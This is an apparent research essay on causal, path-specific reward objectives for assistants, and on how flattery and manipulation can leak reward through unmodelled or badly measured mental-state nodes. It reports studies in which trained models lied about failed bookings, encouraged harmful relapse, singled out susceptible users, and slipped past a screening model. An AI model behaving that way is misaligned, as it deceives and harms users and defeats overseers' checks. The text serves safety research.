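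For an actual study, Dong requires that the effect be reasonably determinate under conceivable ideal interventions, and that researchers be able to identify it, directly or indirectly, from the interventions they have. Total cholesterol fails the first requirement as a cause of heart disease. Overconfidence may well meet the first but fail the second. Researchers can work out the moon's effect from Newton's theory, but they have no comparable theory of how café owners behave.

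So the reply shows that the score can have a meaning, but it doesn't provide the number. A simulator can provide one, but that number depends on the simulator's assumptions, as it did in the two-turn conversation.

It can also be hard to find data on the combination of values that a score requires. Dong doubts that researchers can identify the effect a person's sex would have on their choice of college major if biases about sex were held fixed, because all the data come from a society with those biases. A designer who protects mood but not beliefs has a similar problem, since few owners stay calm when they learn that their café will fail.

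*Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) argues that different interventions on the same psychological construct may have different effects, but that a rough causal estimate can still suggest where to intervene. This is sensible in public health, where researchers can test a promising intervention before recommending it. Rough estimates are riskier in training, which tries many messages and favours those that the estimate happens to overrate.

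### The choice of variables comes first

Whether a message counts as fat-handed depends on the graph. Spirtes points out that whether an action manipulates just one variable depends on which other variables are in the set. If the graph contains B but not E, a message that changes both looks like a clean intervention on B. If the graph contains only T, the same message is a clean but ambiguous intervention on T. Coarser nodes therefore make interventions look more precise but make their effects less predictable.

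Without some prior assumptions, experiments can't settle how finely to divide the user's mind. To decide whether an action is an intervention on X, we have to ask whether it affected everything else only through X. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024) observe in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* that this question already presupposes a causal model.

One response is to allow only treatments, such as drugs and diets, as causes. Dong attributes this view to the statistician Paul Holland, who excludes attributes such as obesity because nobody can change them without changing other characteristics. On this view, the assistant's message could be a cause but the owner's mood could not, so there would be no path through mood to remove. Dong instead asks whether a variable is suitable as a cause in a particular study. The answer can depend on the outcome, as it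 does for total cholesterol with the two diseases.

A designer should also avoid putting T in the same graph as B and E. T is their sum by definition, so nobody can change it while holding both fixed. Spirtes and Scheines draw such definitional links differently from causal arrows.

### HumanLM's six dimensions

Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLM*, present a working answer to the question of how to divide a user's mind. HumanLM is a language model trained to predict what a particular person will write in reply to a news report, a blog post or a chatbot. It describes the person's state under six headings. The examples here are from the café:

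| Dimension | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A general assumption about people or the world | Banks never back small businesses |
| Goal | What the person is trying to do with the reply | Get a second opinion on the rent |
| Value | What the person thinks should matter | Independence matters more than income |
| Stance | Agreement or disagreement with a particular claim | Mostly disagrees that the café is too big |
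| Emotion | A feeling, its strength and its target | Mild irritation at the landlord |
| Communication | How the person builds the message | Blunt, gives no reasons |

Wu and colleagues draw the headings from psychology and linguistics. They separate value from stance because someone who values honesty may still tell a child that Santa Claus is real. They treat emotion separately because two people may both oppose a policy, one outraged and the other worried. Mind2Dialogue, by contrast, mainly sorts the parts of a user's state by how quickly they change.

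The split also has a practical purpose. If training scores only the whole reply, a reply with the right stance and the wrong emotion may score the same as one with the right emotion and the wrong stance, so the score doesn't indicate which part to fix. HumanLM is therefore also trained on one dimension at a time. It writes several descriptions of, say, the person's emotion, and a second language model, the judge, compares them with the person's real reply. The judge identifies one to three key points about emotion in the reply, scores how well each description covers them, and subtracts a penalty for unsupported additions. The resulting score, between 0 and 1, is the reward.

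These scores measure agreement with what a judge can read in a reply. If an owner hid their anxiety well, their reply would not show it, and a description that correctly mentioned the anxiety would lose points.

Wu and colleagues tested HumanLM on six datasets with 216,000 replies from 26,000 people, using a different judge from the one in training. On average, it scored 16.3% higher than the best alternative on each dataset. The scores were low, with HumanLM averaging 13.2 out of 100 and the best single alternative averaging 10.4. HumanLM did worst on conversations with chatbots, the setting closest to the café. It scored 6.08 on that dataset, only 4.3% above the best alternative, and a model trained only on whole replies matched people's states better, averaging 11.4 to HumanLM's 10.8. The chatbot dataset had no profiles of individual users, which may partly explain the low scores.

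In a separate study, 111 people replied to a Reddit post about a personal dilemma, then compared their reply with predictions from three models. Of these participants, 41.4% judged HumanLM's prediction the most similar, against 30.6% and 27.9% for the other two models. This is good evidence that describing a person's state can help a model write replies like that person's. It is weaker evidence that the description of the state is accurate, because participants judged whole replies.

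### What good predictions leave open

HumanLM's dimensions were chosen for describing users, and the scores don't show whether those dimensions are the right causes to separate. Wu and colleagues treat two states as distinct if their similarity falls below a threshold, but two states can sound alike and have opposite effects, as the two kinds of cholesterol do. The belief dimension also records only general assumptions about the world, so it leaves out the beliefs that matter most in the café example. The owner's confidence about covering the rent would have to go under another heading or be omitted.

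The researchers also measured how important each dimension was by correlating its score with the score for the whole reply. On posts about personal dilemmas, goal and stance ranked near the top. But a model that understands a post well will probably get both the stance and the whole reply right, so the correlation doesn't show that changing someone's stance would change their reply.

Suppose two simulators both correctly predict that flattery will give B = 1, E = 3 and the original café rating of 8. In one, the message raises overconfidence and mood separately. In the other, the owner's mood improves only because they have become overconfident:

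```
simulator 1:  message --> B --> rating,   message --> E --> rating
simulator 2:  message --> B --> rating,   B --> E --> rating
```

If the designer protects only B, flattery scores 4 + 0 + 3 = 7 in simulator 1, more than the candid message's 6. In simulator 2, holding B at 0 also holds E at 0, so flattery scores only 4, less than the candid message. The simulators therefore train opposite behaviour, although they make the same predictions about both messages. If the designer protects both B and E, flattery scores 4 in either simulator.

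Statistics alone can't determine the right number of nodes either. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, gives the example of "impaired concentration", a symptom patients may report when their mind goes blank, when they have intrusive thoughts or when they drift off topic. These probably have different causes and effects. Researchers often use factor analysis to find how many hidden variables best explain a set of answers, but Eronen argues that it is a poor guide to causes because different causal structures can explain the same answers equally well.

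*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) makes a related point about questionnaires. A model with one hidden factor may fit people's answers well even if that factor has no effect on the outcome, which depends instead on the separate things the questions measure. For example, a single "attitude" factor could fit a survey of café owners even if only their mood affected the rating.

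### Deciding whether to split a node

None of this gives a designer a formula, but it does suggest an order in which to check things. For overconfidence and mood, the procedure might go as follows:

1. List everything downstream that affects the score. In the café, this includes the rating, the owner's next reply and their state of mind at the next turn.
2. Imagine two users with the same merged value but opposite mixes. One owner is cocky and gloomy, with B = 2 and E = −2, and another is doubtful and cheerful, with B = −2 and E = 2. Both have T = 0. If mood counts three times, their ratings of the same plan differ by 8 points, so the designer should split T.
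3. If the imagined users seem alike, test the merger on real ones. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) describes the assumption to check, which is that messages affect the separate measures only through the one hidden variable. If each measure is also a linear function of that variable, every message should change the measures in the same proportions. Flattery changes B and E in the ratio 1 to 3, and the kind but discouraging message changes them in opposite directions, so T fails. The test should include messages written specifically to pull the parts apart.
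4. Ask whether both parts deserve the same protection. Mood and attachment may both make an owner rate the assistant highly, but a support service should protect only attachment, so they need separate nodes even if they have the same effect on the rating.
5. Check whether the data can support the split. If B and E always move together, the designer can keep both values but protect them as a pair. If only one should be protected, the designer can compute the score under each plausible arrangement of arrows. Where the arrangements disagree about which message wins, as the two simulators do, the designer shouldn't use the score to choose between those messages.
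6. Repeat the test after training, using the messages the assistant has come to favour. A message that raises the rating without changing the merged node or improving the plan is a reason to look for a split that the original test messages missed.

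## How influence escapes through missing or badly measured nodes

However finely a designer divides the user's mind, the graph will leave something out, and some of its nodes will be hard to measure. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both problems, noting that it is unclear how to "carve up reality" into variables and that beliefs and other psychological states are hard to observe. There is an argument that such gaps let manipulation earn reward even when the designer has protected the right nodes:

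1. A path-specific objective credits a message for every effect on reward that it does not attribute to a protected node.
2. The graph omits or mismeasures something in the user's mind that affects the reward.
3. The assistant can send a message that raises its reward along this unmodelled path.
4. Training makes higher-scoring messages more common.

If all of this is true, training favours messages that influence users along the unmodelled path, and the designer mistakes the extra reward for good work.

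The premise about credit follows from Farquhar and colleagues' score, which includes any arrow that runs straight from the message to the rating. When a designer fits the graph to data, that direct arrow captures whatever the nodes don't explain. But a designer can define a path-specific effect over any set of paths, so a stricter designer could credit only the path through the plan.

The premise also assumes that the calculation uses real ratings or a model fitted to them. A designer who computed every reward from the formula "rating = W + B" would give no credit for mood, because mood isn't in the formula. But the formula would be the designer's guess at what users value, and developers collect ratings largely to avoid relying on such guesses.

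### Leaving out mood

Suppose the café's designer includes a node for overconfidence but none for mood. The flattering message gets an actual rating of 8, and holding overconfidence at its baseline lowers the rating to 7.

| What the designer protects | Candid score | Flattering score |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence and mood | 6 | 4 |
| Overconfidence only, with mood missing from the graph | 6 | 7 |
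| Nothing | 6 | 8 |

Flattery scores higher, 7 to 6. The three points that came through the owner's mood look like a direct effect of the message, as they would if the message had helped in some way the designer hadn't thought of.

Leaving out a variable is harmless if every route through it also passes through a protected node. For example, if the owner's confidence is protected, their mood can be left out when it improves only because they have become overconfident.

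Missing nodes can also distort the estimates for the nodes that remain. *A classical regression framework for mediation analysis* shows how the effect of an omitted variable is divided between the estimates for the direct effect and the measured mediator. The division depends on how closely the omitted variable is correlated with the treatment and with the mediator when the other is held fixed.

In the café example, suppose that among owners who received the same message, each extra point of overconfidence comes with s extra points of mood. A designer who can't see mood will conclude that a point of overconfidence adds 1 + s points to the rating. Protecting overconfidence then takes 1 + s points off the flattering message, leaving 7 − s. If s is above 1, the candid message scores higher, because the deduction for overconfidence also removes part of mood's effect.

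This protection fails when a message moves the two variables in opposite directions. The kind but discouraging message, which lowers overconfidence by one point and raises mood by one, gets an ordinary rating of 6. If s is 1.5, the objective adds 2.5 points to make up for the lost confidence, so the message scores 8.5.

### Measuring mood badly

Now suppose the designer includes mood but measures it with a short questionnaire. A message raises mood by *a* points, and each point of mood adds *b* points to the rating. The questionnaire has reliability *k* among users who received the same message, and its errors are random.

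The designer estimates the effect of mood by comparing owners who received the same message. If two owners' questionnaire scores differ by one point, their real moods differ by only k points on average, because the rest of the gap is noise. Their ratings therefore differ by kb, and the designer takes kb to be the effect of one point of mood. The errors cancel out across many owners, so the designer correctly sees that the message raises average mood by a. The objective attributes a × kb to mood and removes it. Since mood really contributed ab, the amount left over is

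ab − kab = (1 − k)ab

The objective counts this remainder as a direct effect of the message and rewards it. Aalen, Stensrud and colleagues (2020), in *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis*, give a correction for medical data that can be rearranged into the same formula. They also point out that measurement error changes how much of the effect is attributed to each path, but not the total effect.

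For flattery, a is 3 and b is 1. If the designer measures overconfidence exactly, the flattering message scores 4 + 3(1 − k), or 7 − 3k.

| Reliability of the mood measure | Mood points that still earn reward | Flattering score | Candid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 6 |
| 0 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

Flattery wins when k is below one third. A node with a reliability of 0 is no better than a missing node.

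A reliability below one third would be poor for a questionnaire but is plausible for a system that guesses people's states from their messages. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, for instance, language models' predictions accounted for only about 14% to 21% of the variation in belief change.

The threshold of one third also depends on flattery lowering plan quality by two points. A subtler message that lowers it by half a point and lifts mood by three would earn more reward than candour at any reliability below 0.83. Training compares many messages, so even a fairly good measure may leave enough reward to favour some of these subtler ones.

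More data only makes the designer surer of the wrong figure. *The trouble with triples* explains that real variation passes from a cause to its effects but measurement error does not. A noisy measure of a mediator therefore accounts for less of the outcome than the mediator itself does, however many people the researchers study.

Designers can easily overestimate the reliability that matters, which is the reliability among owners who received the same message. Suppose real mood has a variance of 1 among those owners and the questionnaire adds noise with a variance of 1, so k is 0.5. If half of owners receive flattery and half receive candour, the three-point gap between the groups adds 2.25 to the variance of real mood. A designer who tests the questionnaire on everyone together will find a reliability of 3.25/4.25, or about 0.76.

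The leak comes from underestimating mood's effect on the rating. If the designer knew that each point of mood adds one point to the rating, random errors in the questionnaire would cancel out over many conversations and flattery would average 4.

Medical statisticians know this bias well. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator*, cite earlier findings that randomly misclassifying a yes-or-no mediator makes the direct effect look too large and the mediated effect too small. *Causation, mediation and explanation* adds that misclassification includes choosing the wrong variable to measure. If flattery raised the rating by making the user grateful, even a precise measure of cheerfulness would miss much of the effect. According to *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, researchers have paid much less attention to measurement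 error than to hidden common causes, even though they can measure psychological variables only indirectly.

### When the error runs the other way

A noisy mood questionnaire can penalize honest bad news as well as reward flattery. A blunt warning about the rent might lower the owner's mood by three points, so that ab is −3. With a reliability of 0.5, the warning still loses 1.5 points even though the designer has protected mood.

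Errors in recording the message have the opposite effect from errors in recording mood. In simulations reported in *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, random error in the mediator (here, mood) led to an underestimate of the mediated effect, while random error in the exposure (here, the message) led to an overestimate. A designer always has the exact text of a message but might mislabel some messages as "flattering" or "candid". The objective could then subtract too much for mood's effect.

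The errors may also depend on who the person is or what they have just read. Hochstedler Webb and Wells studied 20,000 American births to see how far high blood pressure in pregnancy explains the link between a mother's age and premature birth. They allowed the accuracy of diagnosis to vary with the mother's race and insurance. Their two corrections raised the odds ratio for the direct effect of age from 1.12 to about 1.13, and for the effect through blood pressure from 1.01 to about 1.03, so the uncorrected analysis had slightly understated both.

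Measurement errors that depend on the message are especially dangerous in training, because the assistant chooses the message. Suppose the objective subtracts each owner's reported lift in mood from the rating. An assistant could then score higher by persuading flattered owners that they are judging the plan calmly. They would report no change in mood and still give the plan an 8, so the objective would subtract nothing.

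### Variables that stand in for each other

Influence can escape even when the graph is complete and the measurements are perfect. Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that the lack of an incentive to control one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it. An incentive to control the proxy can lead to the same decisions.

For example, a designer might protect the owner's overconfidence from influence but reward enthusiasm for opening the café, since enthusiastic owners tend to follow through. If every message that raises enthusiasm by three points also raises overconfidence by one, the assistant will choose the message that makes the owner most overconfident, even though it has no incentive to increase overconfidence. This side effect grows as training makes the assistant better at producing enthusiasm, whereas an ordinary side effect need not grow.

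Farquhar and colleagues call these incentivised side effects and suggest looking for them by measuring mutual information, or how much knowing one variable tells you about another. If an owner's overconfidence strongly predicts the assistant's score even though the designer has protected that variable, an unprotected variable may be acting as a proxy for it. The designer could protect the proxy too, but in this case that would remove the reward for healthy enthusiasm.

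### A frozen model that learned from influenced users

An unmodelled path can also run through the data a designer used to build the reward. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found such a path in the frozen-preference recommender, even though its graph seems to show that the recommender can't gain by changing users' opinions.

Kenton and colleagues give each variable in a graph a second node for its mechanism, the rule for how it responds to its causes. In their introductory example, a mouse chooses between left and right on slippery ice, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has time to learn this, its rule for choosing will change. An arrow therefore runs from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's.

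"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A trained model with a fixed policy usually doesn't meet this definition, but the process that trained it does. One can therefore test whether a recommender is trying to influence opinions by asking whether training would have produced a different recommender if people had reacted differently to its posts.

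The answer is yes if the designer fitted the click model to the behaviour of users whom earlier posts had influenced:

```
how posts change opinions --> rule for predicting clicks --> recommender's policy
```

None of these arrows appear in the ordinary graph, which shows how variables affect each other but not how the designer arrived at the rules. The graph also fits the kind of click model that Everitt and colleagues intended, one that excludes the effects of influence.

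The same thing can happen with a frozen model of café owners' ratings. If flattering messages average 8 in the logs and candid ones average 6, the model will predict those ratings, and an assistant trained on its predictions will learn to flatter. If praise had never lifted owners' moods, flattering messages would have averaged 5, and the assistant would have learned to be candid. So the assistant's policy depends on how praise affects mood, even though no new user's mood can change its reward.

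This may not count as an incentive to influence the new users, since the assistant would keep flattering them even if they no longer cared for it. But those who still respond to flattery are influenced just as they would be if the assistant had such an incentive.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a graph-based analysis of incentives can be trusted only when no mechanisms except those of decisions have incoming arrows. In the café, this means the rule for computing the rating must not depend on how earlier users reacted to flattery. Ordinary reward models don't meet this condition, because developers fit them to ratings from people whom the messages may have influenced.

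Dividing a system into parts can also hide an incentive. In a common design called actor-critic, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. A graph that treats only the critic as an agent shows no incentive to influence the world, because the critic is rewarded for accurate predictions. A simpler graph that treats the two as one agent shows that together they do have this incentive. A company that trains one model to write messages and another to score them should therefore also analyse the pair as a single system.

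The definition suggests a practical test, in which a designer could train the assistant twice in a simulator, once with users whose mood responds to praise and once with users whose mood doesn't. If the graph leaves out mood, flattery scores 7 in the first run and 4 in the second, so the assistant learns to flatter only in the first. If the designer has protected mood properly, flattery scores 4 in both. The test doubles the amount of training, and the simulator has to include the variable missing from the graph.

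### Training that found the susceptible users

Some of the best-known evidence that training leads models to such messages comes from *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 on approval from simulated users. In each round, the model talked with the users, other language models judged whether the users would approve, and the researchers trained the model on the results.

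In one setting, an assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that failed, and users couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and approved when it encouraged them, so it learned to do so. The model was safety-trained and almost never did this at first, but random variation in its replies was enough for training to reinforce the harmful ones within a few rounds.

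Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users approve of good advice instead. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them and to treat everyone else properly. These users' backgrounds described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted when the researchers removed this description. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also behaved harmfully in tests in the other settings.

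None of these models had a path-specific objective. They earned the users' full approval, so the experiments support the premises about available messages and training, not the one about how the objective assigns credit. But susceptibility is a good example of a node that a designer might leave out:

```
susceptibility           --> what the user writes --> message
message, susceptibility  --> B, E --> rating
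```

Suppose 2% of café owners respond to flattery as before, with B = 1 and E = 3, and the other 98% don't respond at all. Susceptible owners rate flattery 8, and the others rate it 4. A designer whose model has no node for susceptibility estimates that flattery raises overconfidence by 0.02 points and mood by 0.06 on average, and subtracts the sum, 0.08, from the rating of every flattering message.

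| Owner | Candid score | Flattering score |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible (2%) | 6 | 7.92 |
| Everyone else (98%) | 6 | 3.92 |

The assistant does best by flattering only the susceptible owners. This raises the average rating from 6 to 6.04, which few designers would notice. If the designer could measure each owner's overconfidence and mood exactly, the objective would subtract the full four points from the susceptible owners' ratings, and flattery would score 4 with everyone. A node for susceptibility matters most when the designer must rely on averages.

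Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing the behaviour. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they formed up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to avoid bad feedback by talking users out of booking, which was harder to detect and got past the screen.

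The main weakness of this evidence is that it relies on simulated users. Williams and colleagues cite a study from the same period by Wen and co-authors, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about facts and code. The more recent experiments by Sabour and by Akbulut and their co-authors also involved real people, but the researchers instructed chatbots to steer people instead of training the chatbots on users' ratings. The results therefore don't show whether such training would lead chatbots to single out the most susceptible users.

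Newer models may also behave differently from Llama 3. In *CogManip*, GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the instruction to steer users, though training on users' approval could have a stronger effect than an instruction.

### What the remedies cost

The strictest remedy is to protect everything except the path the designer wants. The café assistant would then be rewarded only for changes in the quality of the plan, not for the unexplained part of the rating. Flattery would score 4 and candour 6, even if the designer had never thought of mood. Random errors in measuring the plan do less damage here, because they shrink candour's lead from 2 points to 2k points without reversing it.

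The drawback of such wide protection is that the assistant also gets no credit for unexpected help. For example, it would get none for noticing that the owner was about to miss a licensing deadline, unless the designer had counted deadlines as part of the plan. Someone also has to judge the plan without being swayed by the assistant. The remedy therefore suits an assistant that produces something others can inspect, but not a tutor or counsellor.

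If a node is present but noisy, a designer who knows its reliability, k, can correct the estimate. If mood is estimated to account for 1.5 points of the flattering rating and k is 0.5, the true figure is 1.5/0.5 = 3 points. A designer who doesn't know k can try a range of values. Flattery's corrected score is 7 − 1.5/k, which is at most 5.5 because k can't exceed 1, so candour's score of 6 is higher whatever the reliability is. If mood is estimated to account for only 0.6 points, flattery's corrected score is 7 − 0.6/k, and candour scores higher only if k is below 0.6.

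Medical researchers already use this kind of sensitivity analysis. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015* describes a study of deaths among patients taking antipsychotic drugs. The researchers tried different assumptions about how many of certain medical events their records included, from 75% down to 25%. Some of these events could explain more of the difference in deaths when the researchers assumed a lower percentage.

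Fulcher, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018), in *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding*, say that researchers often have no formal way to choose the values for such an analysis, and that the resulting range for a possible hidden common cause can be too wide to be useful. A validation sample would help, such as a group of owners whose moods an interviewer had carefully assessed, but they say such data are rarely available.

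They propose a method that needs no validation sample, provided that the treatment changes how widely the mediator varies between people. In simulated data with both measurement error and hidden common causes, ordinary regression underestimated the mediated effect by 55%, while their method was off by about 5%. Flattery may well meet the condition, by delighting some owners and barely affecting others. But the method also assumes that a one-point rise in mood raises everyone's rating by the same amount, and that hidden traits which affect both mood and ratings don't change how much a message lifts mood. A trait that makes some owners both more susceptible to praise and more generous with ratings would violate the second assumption.

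Asking more than once can make a measure more reliable. If one question about mood has a reliability of 0.3, flattery scores 6.1 and wins. The average of two such questions with independent errors has a reliability of about 0.46, which lowers flattery's score to 5.6. But the errors may not be independent, since someone who misreads a question once may well misread it again. Repeated questions about mood are also annoying, and may change the mood they are meant to measure.

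Infrequent measurements can also make a mediated effect look smaller than it is. In simulations described in *Methods of analysis for survival outcomes with time-updated mediators*, the resulting estimates were off by 7% in one scenario and 11% in another by the time half of the simulated individuals had experienced the outcome. Models that allow for both change over time and measurement error also need plenty of data. *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding* reports estimation problems with samples of 50 that were less severe in larger samples. A company with millions of users should have enough data overall, but small groups of vulnerable users could still be too small for these models.

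Another precaution is to withhold information about raters from the model. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotators who rate its answers, so it can learn only what works on them on average. Training only on such ratings would make it harder for the assistant to single out susceptible people. The assistant would also lose some ability to adapt to individual users, and flattery that pleases most annotators would still earn reward.

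A company can also check for changes in belief after release without relying on the graph. It could randomly assign some users to a baseline assistant and ask everyone the same questions several weeks later. Comparing the two groups' answers would reveal an effect on any belief the survey covers, whichever path the effect took. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute. In the therapy setting where 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model did no worse than the original on tests of flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training improved models' scores on these tests without removing the harmful behaviour.

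Random surveys can also miss targeted influence. If an assistant flatters only the susceptible 2% of café owners and raises their overconfidence by one point, the average across all owners rises by 0.02 points. If overconfidence has a standard deviation of one point, a company would need about 39,000 owners in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, or twice as many if the survey's reliability were 0.5. If it could identify the susceptible owners in advance and survey only them, 16 in each group would be enough.
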